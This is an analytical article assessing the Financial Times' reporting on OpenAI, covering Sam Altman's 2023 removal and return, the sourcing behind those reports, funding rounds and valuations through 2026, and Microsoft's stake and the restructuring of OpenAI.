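# The Financial Times on OpenAI: Altman's removal, the funding rounds, the restructuring and safety testing

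## OpenAI's structure and the FT's account of Altman's removal

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit research group. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work, benefits humanity. Larger models needed more capital, and in 2019 OpenAI took $1bn from Microsoft and created a commercial subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. The subsidiary's investors got no seats on the nonprofit's board. The board's directors owed their duty to "humanity", according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. They also had the power to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

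OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three were co-founders: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them, but he had his job back by the following Tuesday night.

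The Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper, covered those days closely and has continued to report on the company, mainly through Cristina Criddle, George Hammond, Madhumita Murgia and Richard Waters. Since April 2024 the paper has also licensed its articles to OpenAI. OpenAI's *We're bringing the Financial Times' world-class journalism to ChatGPT* (2024) announced that the chatbot would be able to show attributed summaries and quotes from FT articles, with links. The FT had already bought ChatGPT access for all its staff. The paper's own news report, summarised in the Benton Institute's *The Financial Times and OpenAI strike content licensing deal* (2024), led with the use of archived articles to train models. The price is unknown, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* (2024). The Next Web, a technology site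 owned by the FT, included a "full disclosure" line naming its owner in *OpenAI to train LLMs on Financial Times content* (2024). The deal came five months after the crisis, so it is relevant to the FT's later OpenAI coverage but not to the reports below.

Much of that coverage rests on people the paper did not name. A Saturday report, *OpenAI staff and investors swing behind Altman returning as CEO*, cites "three people briefed on the discussions". They may not be independent sources, since all three may have heard the same thing on the same call. "Briefed" means that somebody told them what was happening. (People "with direct knowledge" ought to be closer to the events, while "familiar with the matter" can cover almost anybody.) The reader has to infer from the rest of the article what the three stood to gain. One was "a leading investor in OpenAI". The discussions were about reinstating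 Altman, and they took place as the company was preparing a sale of employee shares at an $86bn valuation. People in that position had a financial stake in his return, and some reason to make it look inevitable.

### The investors' weekend

The FT's first-night report, *OpenAI schism leads to Sam Altman's ousting*, contained very little inside information. One person familiar with the situation told the paper that Microsoft heard the news only "minutes" before everybody else. Much of the rest came from public posts, including those in which Brockman announced that he was quitting and named Sutskever and the three outside directors as the people behind Altman's removal. "Schism" was a strong word for the headline, because the reporters had signs of a split but no source, named or unnamed, who could tell them what it was about.

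On Saturday, the Financial Times' *OpenAI's Sam Altman ousted over 'breakdown in communication', memo says* reported on a note to staff from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. The FT had seen the memo and acknowledged that Axios had reported it first. Lightcap wrote that Altman's dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with "our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". The FT also gave two explanations from unnamed people that fit poorly with the memo. One person said directors were worried about Altman's attempt to raise as much as $100bn for a chip company. Others described a widening split between colleagues who wanted to release products quickly and those who put safety first. Lightcap was not on the board, though, and he admitted that the announcement "took us all by surprise", so his memo is better evidence of what the executives understood a day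 later than of what the directors had been thinking.

The FT then published its report on the investors. The opening sentence said several people were confident they could remove the board and restore Altman that weekend, but further down, the article attributed that confidence to one person, the leading investor. Someone else involved in the effort told the FT, "The whole board will resign, the whole board." Two venture investors were hedging, promising to back Altman whether he returned to OpenAI or started something new. The article's own reporting therefore supported a more cautious opening.

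Other outlets were more cautious. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO* reported that investors were "making efforts" to bring him back and that Altman was considering returning, on condition of a new board. By Sunday afternoon, Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) of Bloomberg were reporting an impasse over the board's makeup and role. That night the directors named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive, and The Verge's *OpenAI board in discussions with Sam Altman to return as CEO* (2023) carried an update saying the deal had fallen apart.

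The investor's forecast for the weekend was wrong but seems to have been sincere. The evidence emerged in 2026, when a federal court in Oakland heard a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, who accused Altman and the company of abandoning their charitable purpose. The exhibits included texts between Altman and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board had made interim chief executive on the Friday. Field reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that Altman asked in these texts why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". On Monday morning Murati told Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, that they were close to getting the board to resign. He answered, "For real this time?" People on Altman's side had evidently thought they were close before. The FT still gave the forecast more prominence than it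 deserved, because it came from an interested party.

The paper quickly adjusted its account. Its reconstruction of the weekend, *Board battles over OpenAI's future exposed by Sam Altman sacking*, attributed the expectation to "some investors", who had treated a reinstatement as "almost a foregone conclusion" until an informal Sunday deadline passed. The Monday reporting holds up even better. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a licensed copy of the FT's story with additional reporting from Bloomberg, said 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations said the board was ready to test whether they meant it. This closely matches Murati's texts from the early hours of that Monday, in which she told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Sutskever confirmed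 in court that the remaining directors also met the rival company Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

Altman returned on Tuesday under a compromise. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor, who became chair, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. The outgoing directors had insisted on this and on an independent investigation, one person with knowledge of the talks told the FT, whose report The Irish Times published as *Microsoft will have observer role on OpenAI's new board* (2023). The prediction that "the whole board" would go was wrong, because D'Angelo, one of the four who had dismissed Altman,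 still had a vote on whether Altman stayed.

### "Moving too fast"

The Saturday report on the investors also quoted one investor's explanation of the affair: "They had an argument about moving too fast. That's it."

The FT wrote in its reconstruction a day or two later that none of the outside investors had yet received a clear reason for the dismissal, so an investor who named a sole cause was either repeating something from Altman's side or guessing. A guess would have been reasonable. Sutskever co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that he suggested at a staff meeting that the removal was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity", which some employees took as a hint about speed. Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people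 regard advanced AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

But nearly everyone in a position to know rejected it. Reuters' *OpenAI appoints new boss as Altman joins Microsoft in Silicon Valley twist* (2023) reported that Shear did so on his first day. Toner wrote after stepping down that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". Fortune carried her denial in December 2023, along with her statement to the Wall Street Journal that the issue was trust, not AI safety. One might discount her denial a little, because the investor Vinod Khosla had publicly blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", and a slowdown was an unpopular motive to admit at a company where almost everyone had just threatened to resign. Still, she denied a motive that would have been more flattering to someone in her line of work.

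WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed Altman's removal, also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024.

Safety was still relevant, and the denials can mislead on this point as much as the investor did. The forum post *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)* quotes at length from a May 2024 podcast interview in which Toner said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well they worked. Sutskever told the court that the way Altman behaved did not help the company reach any "grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely among those goals. Murati wrote in texts from the weekend that the directors did not want Altman's "hand on agi". A board can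 be content with the speed of the work and still dismiss a chief executive whose account of the safety checks it does not trust. The directors complained that they could not find out what the policy was in practice, which is different from the dispute over policy that the investor heard or imagined.

The FT was slow to drop the speed explanation. Later that week Waters and Thornhill's (2023) long feature, *OpenAI and the rift at the heart of Silicon Valley*, centred on the clash between techno-capitalism and the caution of people who worry about the far future. They correctly noted that the directors had not explained the immediate cause. As a clue, they offered a paper Toner had co-written, which implicitly criticised Altman for releasing ChatGPT without detailed safety testing. Toner later said the press had "way overplayed" that paper. Her complaint was that Altman then lied to other directors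 to push her off the board. The feature is much better on who held power at OpenAI than on why the board removed Altman. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who sat on an advisory board with Toner and McCauley, told the FT that OpenAI's directors had authority "on paper", while much of the real power lay with Altman, the employees and Microsoft, and the week's events support his view.

### "No one big problem"

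The best-placed source of the week appeared in the FT's weekend reconstruction, which was updated after Altman's return and ran in The Irish Times as *'I've never seen anything like this'*. "There was no one big problem," said a person with direct knowledge of the board's thinking, who added that the directors had reached a point where "they couldn't believe what Sam told them". Only the four directors and the few people they had confided in could have fitted that description in November 2023.

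The directors said something similar on the record. Their Sunday statement, quoted in DW's *Ousted OpenAI chief Sam Altman to join Microsoft*, said Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Six months later, in an interview reported by Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Toner used nearly the same words as the FT's source. She said that after years of this, all four had concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". In video testimony played to the Oakland jury in May 2026, she spoke of a "pattern of behavior" and "no one single cause", as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. McCauley also described "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" in her deposition, which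 The Mendocino Voice (2026) covered.

These accounts are closer to one confirmation of the FT's quote than three, because the source may have been Toner, McCauley or somebody who had listened to either of them, and a person who repeats her own reasons two years later has not corroborated them. The match does show that the FT reported the board's view correctly, at a time when it was hearing far more from the other side. It doesn't show that the view was justified, and the former directors have a stake in that question because the decision was theirs and it failed badly.

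WilmerHale's review is more helpful on why the directors dismissed Altman than on whether he deserved their distrust. The firm interviewed dozens of people, went through more than 30,000 documents and attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in trust". It also concluded that the board's original announcement about candour accurately gave the directors' reasons. The summary contains little about whether the distrust was deserved beyond the findings that the directors acted within their broad discretion and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm was also not wholly detached. Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, chose the firm and oversaw its work, as OpenAI (2023) announced. The firm also relied in part on the recollections of the same four directors.

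Murati and Sutskever are more useful, because both worked under Altman every day. When asked whether she had thought him honest by the autumn of 2023, Murati paused for a long time and said "Not always", according to the Reuters report in The Standard. She described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", in testimony quoted by the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). In September 2022, long before the crisis, she had written Altman a memo complaining of "constant panic" and shifting priorities, and of learning about his concerns from other people. The memo supports her account of a difficult boss but is much weaker evidence that he lied, and she herself called her concerns "completely management related".

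Sutskever went further, testifying that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had compiled a 52-page document with evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying". He wrote it at the board's request, so it is closer to a case against Altman than a neutral account. But he also had a strong financial reason to keep quiet, since he put his stake in OpenAI at about $7bn at the time of the trial.

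Even these two accounts are connected. Field reports that Murati gave Sutskever screenshots and other material, which he took to the board, and Toner testified that the pair's concerns had materially advanced the directors' own. Much of what the FT's source "couldn't believe" may therefore have come from Murati.

The FT's coverage that November missed that Murati, the interim chief executive, had helped to bring about Altman's removal. Its reconstruction presented her as "a close Altman lieutenant" whom the plotters tipped off only because she would have to step into his job. In March 2024, the New York Times journalist Mike Isaac (2024) announced his paper's report that she had approached the board with concerns about Altman in the weeks before his removal. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed getting rid of Altman "for a long time". But she was also the first to sign the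 staff letter demanding his return. Toner complained in her testimony that Murati had waited to see how the wind would blow without realising that "she was the wind".

Some of the examples behind the "pattern" have innocent readings. Toner said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. But commenters on the forum post pointed out that OpenAI had treated the launch internally as a low-key research preview, and that the underlying model had been available to developers for months. Toner also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, the company's venture fund. OpenAI replied that the fund was in his name temporarily, for speed, and that he had no financial interest in it. Toner anticipated such replies, saying that Altman could always find an innocuous explanation for any single case but that the accumulation mattered. Her argument is fair, but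 it is very hard for outsiders to test because the directors have not made most of the cases public.

Altman denies the charge. He told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and blamed "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings, and Taylor testified that he had been forthright about his conflicts of interest. The new board had taken Altman's side two years earlier, after Toner and McCauley criticised the company in The Economist. Taylor and Summers replied there that WilmerHale had found no safety motive behind the removal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). They also called Altman "highly forthcoming", as Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors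 and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reported. Both men joined the board after the events in dispute, so they could vouch for how Altman treated them but not for what he had told their predecessors. The jury did not decide whether he had deceived the board, because it rejected Musk's claims as filed too late.

Altman also criticised how the directors removed him, and WilmerHale's findings largely support him on this. The firm found that the directors acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to answer their concerns.

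## Funding rounds and valuations

When its board dismissed Altman, OpenAI was preparing a share sale that valued the company at $86bn. In November 2026 new investors paid a price that valued it at $1.25tn. The FT broke some of the news between those two deals and followed Bloomberg, the Wall Street Journal or CNBC on the rest. Its figures often seem to contradict theirs, or its own from a few weeks earlier.

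A pre-money valuation is what investors judge a company to be worth before they put in their cash, and the post-money valuation adds that cash. An investor who puts $10bn into a company valued at $90bn pre-money gets 10% of a company worth $100bn post-money. In a secondary sale, existing holders sell their shares to someone else and the company receives nothing, so there is only one valuation.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Basis |
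|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6bn | $157bn | post-money |
| March 2025 | $40bn | $300bn | post-money |
| October 2025 | $6.6bn of existing shares | $500bn | secondary sale, no new money |
| March 2026 | $122bn | $852bn | post-money ($730bn pre-money) |
| Autumn 2026, still open | $11bn closed, up to $20bn sought | $1.25tn | pre-money |

### The rounds of 2024 and 2025

The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the 2024 round in late August, and in September Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to raise $6.5bn at a valuation of $150bn before the new money. OpenAI finally raised $6.6bn at $157bn, which is almost exactly the earlier valuation plus the new money. The FT's main contribution was to report, as the round closed, that OpenAI had asked investors not to back rivals such as Anthropic and Musk's xAI.

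Altman later gave a narrower account under oath in Musk's lawsuit. He denied a general ban, but said that investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose it if they made non-passive investments in competitors. The two accounts could both be true, since OpenAI may have asked for more in negotiations than it wrote into the contract. Any restriction did not bind every investor for long, as by December 2026 the FT was quoting one who held shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

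The FT was ahead on the next round. At the end of January 2025 it reported that SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, was in talks to invest $15bn to $25bn in OpenAI. Within a day, The Wall Street Journal reported that the whole round could reach $40bn. The deal announced on 31 March was for $40bn. SoftBank's share was $30bn, which was above the FT's range and partly dependent on OpenAI's restructuring. The FT has since given the size of the round as $41bn, which is also correct, because SoftBank's co-investors contributed $11bn instead of the planned $10bn.

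In August 2025, Bloomberg was the first to report the share sale at a $500bn valuation, two months before current and former employees sold their shares. The FT then used that valuation as its baseline for the much larger round that followed.

### The $110bn announcement

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published on 27 February, announced "$110B in new investment at a $730B pre-money valuation". Amazon accounted for $50bn of it, and Nvidia and SoftBank for $30bn each. The FT's story of the same day, which ran in The Irish Times as *OpenAI secures up to €93bn in record funding deal*, added the conditions of the investment and the forecasts that people close to the deal were using to justify the valuation.

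The three reported valuations of this round are all correct, but they include different amounts of the new money. OpenAI was valued at $730bn before the investment and $840bn with the initial $110bn included. Other investors joined over the following month, bringing the total raised to $122bn and the valuation to $852bn, the figure OpenAI gave when it closed the round on 31 March. The FT had told its readers to expect "a further $10 billion or so" from sovereign wealth funds and investment firms, about $2bn less than the later investors added.

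The value of OpenAI's existing business rose 46% between the $500bn share sale and this round, to $730bn. Comparing $500bn with $852bn overstates the rise at 70%, because the $852bn includes the cash investors put in during this round.

The cash had also not all arrived. The FT's opening sentence said the round "could raise as much as" $110bn, which was more careful than the company's wording, and the article went on to explain why:

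- Nvidia and SoftBank would each pay their $30bn in three instalments.
- Amazon would pay $15bn at first. The other $35bn would follow when OpenAI either went public or built AGI.

If the instalments were equal and the first fell due at closing, OpenAI received about $35bn from the three companies at that point. The post-money figures count the whole sum, including instalments not yet paid. Some of the investors also had to raise the money. By the autumn SoftBank was reportedly raising about $11bn in bonds to cover its next payment, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*.

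Amazon's investment of up to $50bn came with an agreement that OpenAI would spend $100bn on Amazon's chips and computing power over eight years. Together with an existing $38bn contract, Amazon could expect $138bn of orders. The FT pointed out that much of the new capital would go back to the technology companies providing it. A supplier that will get much of its money back in orders can afford to overpay for the shares, so the $730bn valuation is weaker evidence of what OpenAI was worth than the same price from a pension fund would have been.

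The story also reported that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, might sell up to $10bn of its $180bn stake to pay for staff and grants. That would have been a secondary sale, with nothing in it for the company. (The article describes the Foundation as "spun off from the company last year", which is the wrong way round, as the nonprofit came first.)

### How the February forecasts fared

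According to the FT's most recent report, OpenAI will list on the stock market in the first half of 2027. People with knowledge of the company's plans had earlier told the FT that it could list "as early as the end of this year", and OpenAI filed confidentially with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June. But in August Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, and in September Altman called it "an ill-advised moment to go public". He cited safety, saying he wanted OpenAI to get used to a new level of AI capability without the pressures of being newly public.

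The delay postpones the proceeds of the share offering. It also postpones Amazon's $35bn, unless Amazon and OpenAI have changed the terms or OpenAI builds AGI first. The $35bn is slightly more than the $30bn OpenAI set out to raise from private investors in the autumn.

The revenue forecast has done better. In February one person with knowledge of the finances gave the FT figures of roughly $13bn for 2025, $30bn for 2026 and more than $60bn for 2027. By December OpenAI was telling investors to expect $35bn in 2026 and $105bn in 2027, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the FT's latest report. The $35bn looks plausible because OpenAI's monthly sales grew by more than 70% in the third quarter and reached an annual rate of about $50bn in September. That implies around $10bn for the third quarter, at least $12bn for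 the fourth and a similar amount for the first half. The $105bn is only a forecast, and it rose by about three-quarters in ten months while the company was looking for money.

The FT also reported that OpenAI had cut its plans for buying computing power from roughly $1.4tn to about $600bn. The cut is smaller than it sounds, because the $1.4tn was spread over eight years and the $600bn runs only to 2030. If the spending were even, it would fall from $175bn a year to about $120bn. It is also unclear whether the $600bn was a commitment or a target, which OpenAI could miss without breaching a contract. The FT's source, who had direct knowledge of the deal, called it purchase commitments, but Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, writes that OpenAI presented about $600bn to investors that month as a target for total spending. The total has since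 grown or been counted differently. In July The Information, a technology news site, reported chip and data-centre commitments of more than $665bn, as quoted by Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

The FT linked that retreat to the end of a much larger deal with Nvidia. Nvidia was to have invested $100bn in OpenAI, which would have bought millions of Nvidia's processors. The FT called the deal "mooted" and said the companies had abandoned it. "Mooted" is fair, since they had announced only a letter of intent in September 2025. OpenAI's announcement fits the FT's account. It lists Nvidia as buying $30bn of shares, and its summary of the investment doesn't mention the other $70bn.

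### The autumn 2026 round

The FT was first again in September. On the 15th it reported that big investors had approached OpenAI about investing at a valuation of roughly $1.2tn, and that the talks were at an early stage. Bloomberg ran a similar story the same day. A day later The New York Times reported that the investors had proposed $1.2tn but OpenAI thought it should get at least $1.5tn. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, describes this sequence and adds that the higher figure would roughly double the previous valuation of $730bn. But the spring round valued the company at $852bn including the new money, so for investors who bought then, $1.5tn would have been a rise of about 76%.

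On 29 September Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30bn at a valuation of around $1.4tn, excluding the new money. The story, which The Straits Times ran as *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026), described the round as a bridge to give OpenAI capital in place of a listing. One person told Bloomberg that investors were leading the demand. The Information reported the same talks that day and added that nobody had signed a term sheet.

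The case for $1.4tn relied on revenue. OpenAI had indicated to investors that its annualised revenue for September was $70bn, and the FT was among the outlets that reported this figure, as Rozhdestvenskaya (2026) noted in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Annualised revenue is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve, so at a company growing this fast it is well above the calendar year's total. On 8 October the FT corrected the figure, reporting that the company was now telling investors $50bn, in a story that The Irish Times ran as *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). Reuters found its own source for "almost $50 billion" the same day, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*.

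Deutscher describes the $50bn as net revenue, so part of the gap may come from what OpenAI subtracted rather than from lost sales. Either way, the FT accurately reported the figure investors heard in September, which was about 40% too high.

The valuation then fell, but proportionally less than the revenue figure. On 22 October CNBC was first to report that OpenAI was close to raising up to $30bn at $1.25tn, in a round led by investors from the United Arab Emirates and the American fund Coatue. The FT, citing documents it had seen, reported that some investors had pushed back against $1.4tn. Despite the cut, the price was higher relative to sales, at 25 times annualised revenue of $50bn, compared with 20 times at the earlier figures of $1.4tn and $70bn.

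The amount also fell. On 30 October the FT reported that OpenAI was seeking about $20bn, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). A week later Bloomberg reported that investors had wired $11bn, and Deutscher's account of that story says up to $9bn more was to come. The total of up to $20bn matches the FT's figure. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) confirmed the $11bn through its own source, and two investors told the agency that SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX had taken part.

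As of early December the round is still open. On 1 December the FT, citing six people familiar with the fundraising, reported that OpenAI had received about $11bn, was struggling to find the rest and had given investors more time. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reproduces a social media post of 12 November that attributes a higher figure, $15bn, to CNBC. The extra $4bn could be money investors had promised but not yet paid, though that is a guess. The $11bn figure has much better support.

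OpenAI made an operating loss of about $13.5bn in the third quarter, including the cost of paying staff in shares. The Information reports that the company is on track to burn $45bn of cash this year. At that rate, $11bn would last about three months and $20bn just over five.

### Why the figures disagree, and who gains from them

Between mid-September and early November, reporters put OpenAI's valuation at $1.2tn, $1.5tn, $1.4tn and $1.25tn, and probably none of them made a mistake. The $1.2tn figure was a bid, made while the asking price was $1.5tn. The asking price was later $1.4tn, and buyers eventually bought at a valuation of $1.25tn. Reuters and the FT still disagree about whether the company started at $1.5tn or $1.4tn, because OpenAI valued itself at one figure and asked investors for a slightly lower one.

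The amounts varied for a similar reason. A headline has room for only one figure, which could be a target, a ceiling, a signed commitment or money already transferred. The difference between pre-money and post-money valuations, which caused much confusion in the spring, hardly matters here because adding $20bn to $1.25tn changes it by less than 2%.

The FT's first figure, $1.2tn, was closest to the final price. This was partly luck, because the paper could not have known in September that OpenAI would have to revise its revenue. But a price that investors propose to the company is more informative than one the company hopes for, since somebody has at least considered paying it.

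Leaks can also affect the price they describe. A report that OpenAI is seeking $1.4tn helps the company by giving later investors a number to measure any discount against, and it helps existing shareholders who want to sell or to show a gain. The claim that investors are leading the demand has the same effect, but it is hard to reconcile with what a financial adviser told the FT in December, that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors and that not one wealthy client was interested. Perhaps demand was strong in September and faded once the revenue figure changed and Anthropic went public at $1.5tn, below the $2tn investors had expected. One of the FT's sources called OpenAI "the biggest loser" from that listing, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*.

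Two investors told the FT that OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25tn unless the mood improves. An investor who has not yet signed could benefit from saying this, since it could help them get a lower price. The remark would deserve more weight if it came from someone who had already invested at that valuation, because it would go against their own interest.

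## Microsoft's stake and the restructuring

Part of the money OpenAI raised in March 2025 depended on a restructuring that Microsoft could block. Under a December 2024 plan, OpenAI's commercial arm would have become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests, and would have run the business without the nonprofit's supervision. In May 2025 OpenAI decided to keep that supervision, and on 28 October it completed the rest of the plan, known as the recapitalisation. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13bn since 2019, bargained for about a year over what it would get in return. The FT relied on unnamed people on both sides to cover the talks, and the two companies have since published enough of the terms to check most of what those people said.

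### What Microsoft held before 2025

Microsoft reportedly had a claim on roughly 49% of OpenAI's profits, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Many reports less accurately called this a "49 per cent stake" in OpenAI. Investors in the commercial arm bought a share of future profits up to a cap, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft could not choose OpenAI's directors, and its claim would have ended at the cap, whereas someone with 49% of a company's ordinary shares can normally vote on its directors and gains from every rise in its value. OpenAI also had no profits to share. It expected to lose $5bn in 2024 on revenue of $3.7bn, according to Fortune (2024).

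The FT's descriptions of Microsoft's stake varied. In December 2024 it called Microsoft the "largest shareholder" in OpenAI, although OpenAI had no ordinary shares until the recapitalisation. Its 2025 stories were better, because they treated equity as something Microsoft would receive in exchange for its $13bn. But readers could easily misunderstand the June report that discussions over the stake ranged from 20% to 49%, because 49% was also Microsoft's old share of profits.

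Microsoft also had a commercial contract with OpenAI that ran to 2030. It gave Microsoft the exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models, first refusal on supplying the company's computing power, and 20% of its revenue "up to $92bn", according to *Microsoft prepared to walk away from high-stakes OpenAI talks* (Criddle, Kinder and colleagues, 2025).

OpenAI could limit these rights by declaring that it had built AGI, which Microsoft would then have had no right to use. The decision belonged to OpenAI's board, according to the FT's December 2024 story, *OpenAI seeks to unlock investment by ditching 'AGI' clause with Microsoft*. But the board may have had less discretion than this suggests. The Information reported later that month that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI, as Maxwell (2024) recounts in *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of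 'AGI'*. OpenAI would need a system capable of generating at least $100bn in profits, which was a long way off for a company losing $5bn a year.

### The talks and the October deal

By May 2025 Microsoft was "a key holdout" against the restructuring, according to an FT story in The Irish Times (2025). Three people with direct knowledge of the talks told the FT that Microsoft was offering to take a smaller equity stake if it could keep using technology OpenAI developed after 2030.

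In June, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had considered halting the talks and relying on its existing contract, according to people with knowledge of its plans. Microsoft could wait, but OpenAI had to complete the restructuring by the end of the year. Otherwise, SoftBank could cut its $30bn investment by $10bn, and other investors could ask for some of their money back.

Microsoft's side had a good reason to talk to the FT, because a threat to walk away is only useful if the other side hears it. One person close to OpenAI told the FT that Microsoft was "just making OpenAI sweat". OpenAI's side may also have been using the press to apply pressure. That week the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was considering accusing Microsoft of anti-competitive behaviour. The FT's headline sounds more ominous than its article, which also said that the two sides were meeting daily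 and hoped to reach a deal.

Microsoft stayed with OpenAI, and the companies announced a non-binding memorandum on 11 September, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. They signed a definitive agreement in October. The June story may still be right, because a company can be prepared to leave and still get terms it likes. The table compares the old contract, as the FT described it, with the terms in Microsoft (2025) and with the amendment the companies agreed six months later.

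| Issue | Before | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | Capped claim on profits | About 27%, worth $135bn | Not changed |
| Use of models and products | To 2030, excluding AGI | Through 2032, including AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Sale of access to models | Microsoft has exclusive rights | Only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI | Through any cloud |
| Supply of computing power | Microsoft has first refusal | First refusal dropped; OpenAI buys a further $250bn of cloud services | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |
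| Share of OpenAI's revenue | 20% | Continues until a panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 regardless of AGI, with a total cap |

Microsoft got the longer access that the FT's sources had said it wanted, but it is harder to tell whether it gave up equity in return, the concession the FT described in May. Microsoft says its stake was 32.5% before OpenAI's recent funding rounds. The rounds of October 2024 and March 2025 sold about 4% and 13% of the company to investors, which alone would account almost exactly for the fall to 27%. Any concession must therefore already be reflected in the 32.5%, and neither company has published what Microsoft would otherwise have received.

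Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on computing power. Fortune described this as relinquishing "cloud exclusivity", which is too broad. OpenAI still had to run its API, the service that gives developers access to its models, on Microsoft's cloud for everyone except US national-security customers. The $250bn of orders was generous compensation. A person who had discussed the talks with Microsoft's executives told the FT in June that the stock market cared more about Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI than about its equity. Microsoft's annual filing shows $24.1bn of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). Most of it must be payment for cloud services, since even a 20% share of the $35bn in sales that OpenAI expects for the whole of 2026 would be $7bn.

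Microsoft's remaining exclusivity ended in April 2026. Amazon, which had agreed in February to invest in OpenAI, wanted to offer OpenAI's technology. Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing that arrangement but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Under the amended agreement, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. The companies do not appear to have changed the terms since.

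The amendment also casts doubt on the $92bn limit that the FT reported for Microsoft's share of revenue. heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* confirms the 20% share, but Microsoft (2026) presented the total cap as new, ten months after the FT had described one. The new cap may simply be lower, or the $92bn may have been the cap on Microsoft's old claim to profits, mistakenly applied to the revenue share.

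### How the AGI clause ended

In December 2024 the FT reported that OpenAI was discussing whether to remove the AGI clause so that Microsoft would keep investing. It cited multiple people with knowledge of the discussions, who stressed that the board had not decided. By June 2025 the FT described the clause as "likely to be dropped".

The October agreement kept a version of the AGI clause. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. A verified declaration would end the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive rights, but it would no longer cut Microsoft off from the most advanced models, as the clause was originally meant to do. The FT's sources were therefore right about what Microsoft would gain, although the mechanism they described was wrong at that point.

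In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said the definition of AGI and the process for establishing it had not changed. Two months later they agreed that the revenue payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The programmer Willison (2026), who has traced the clause's history, concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Directions on Microsoft reads the phrase the same way.

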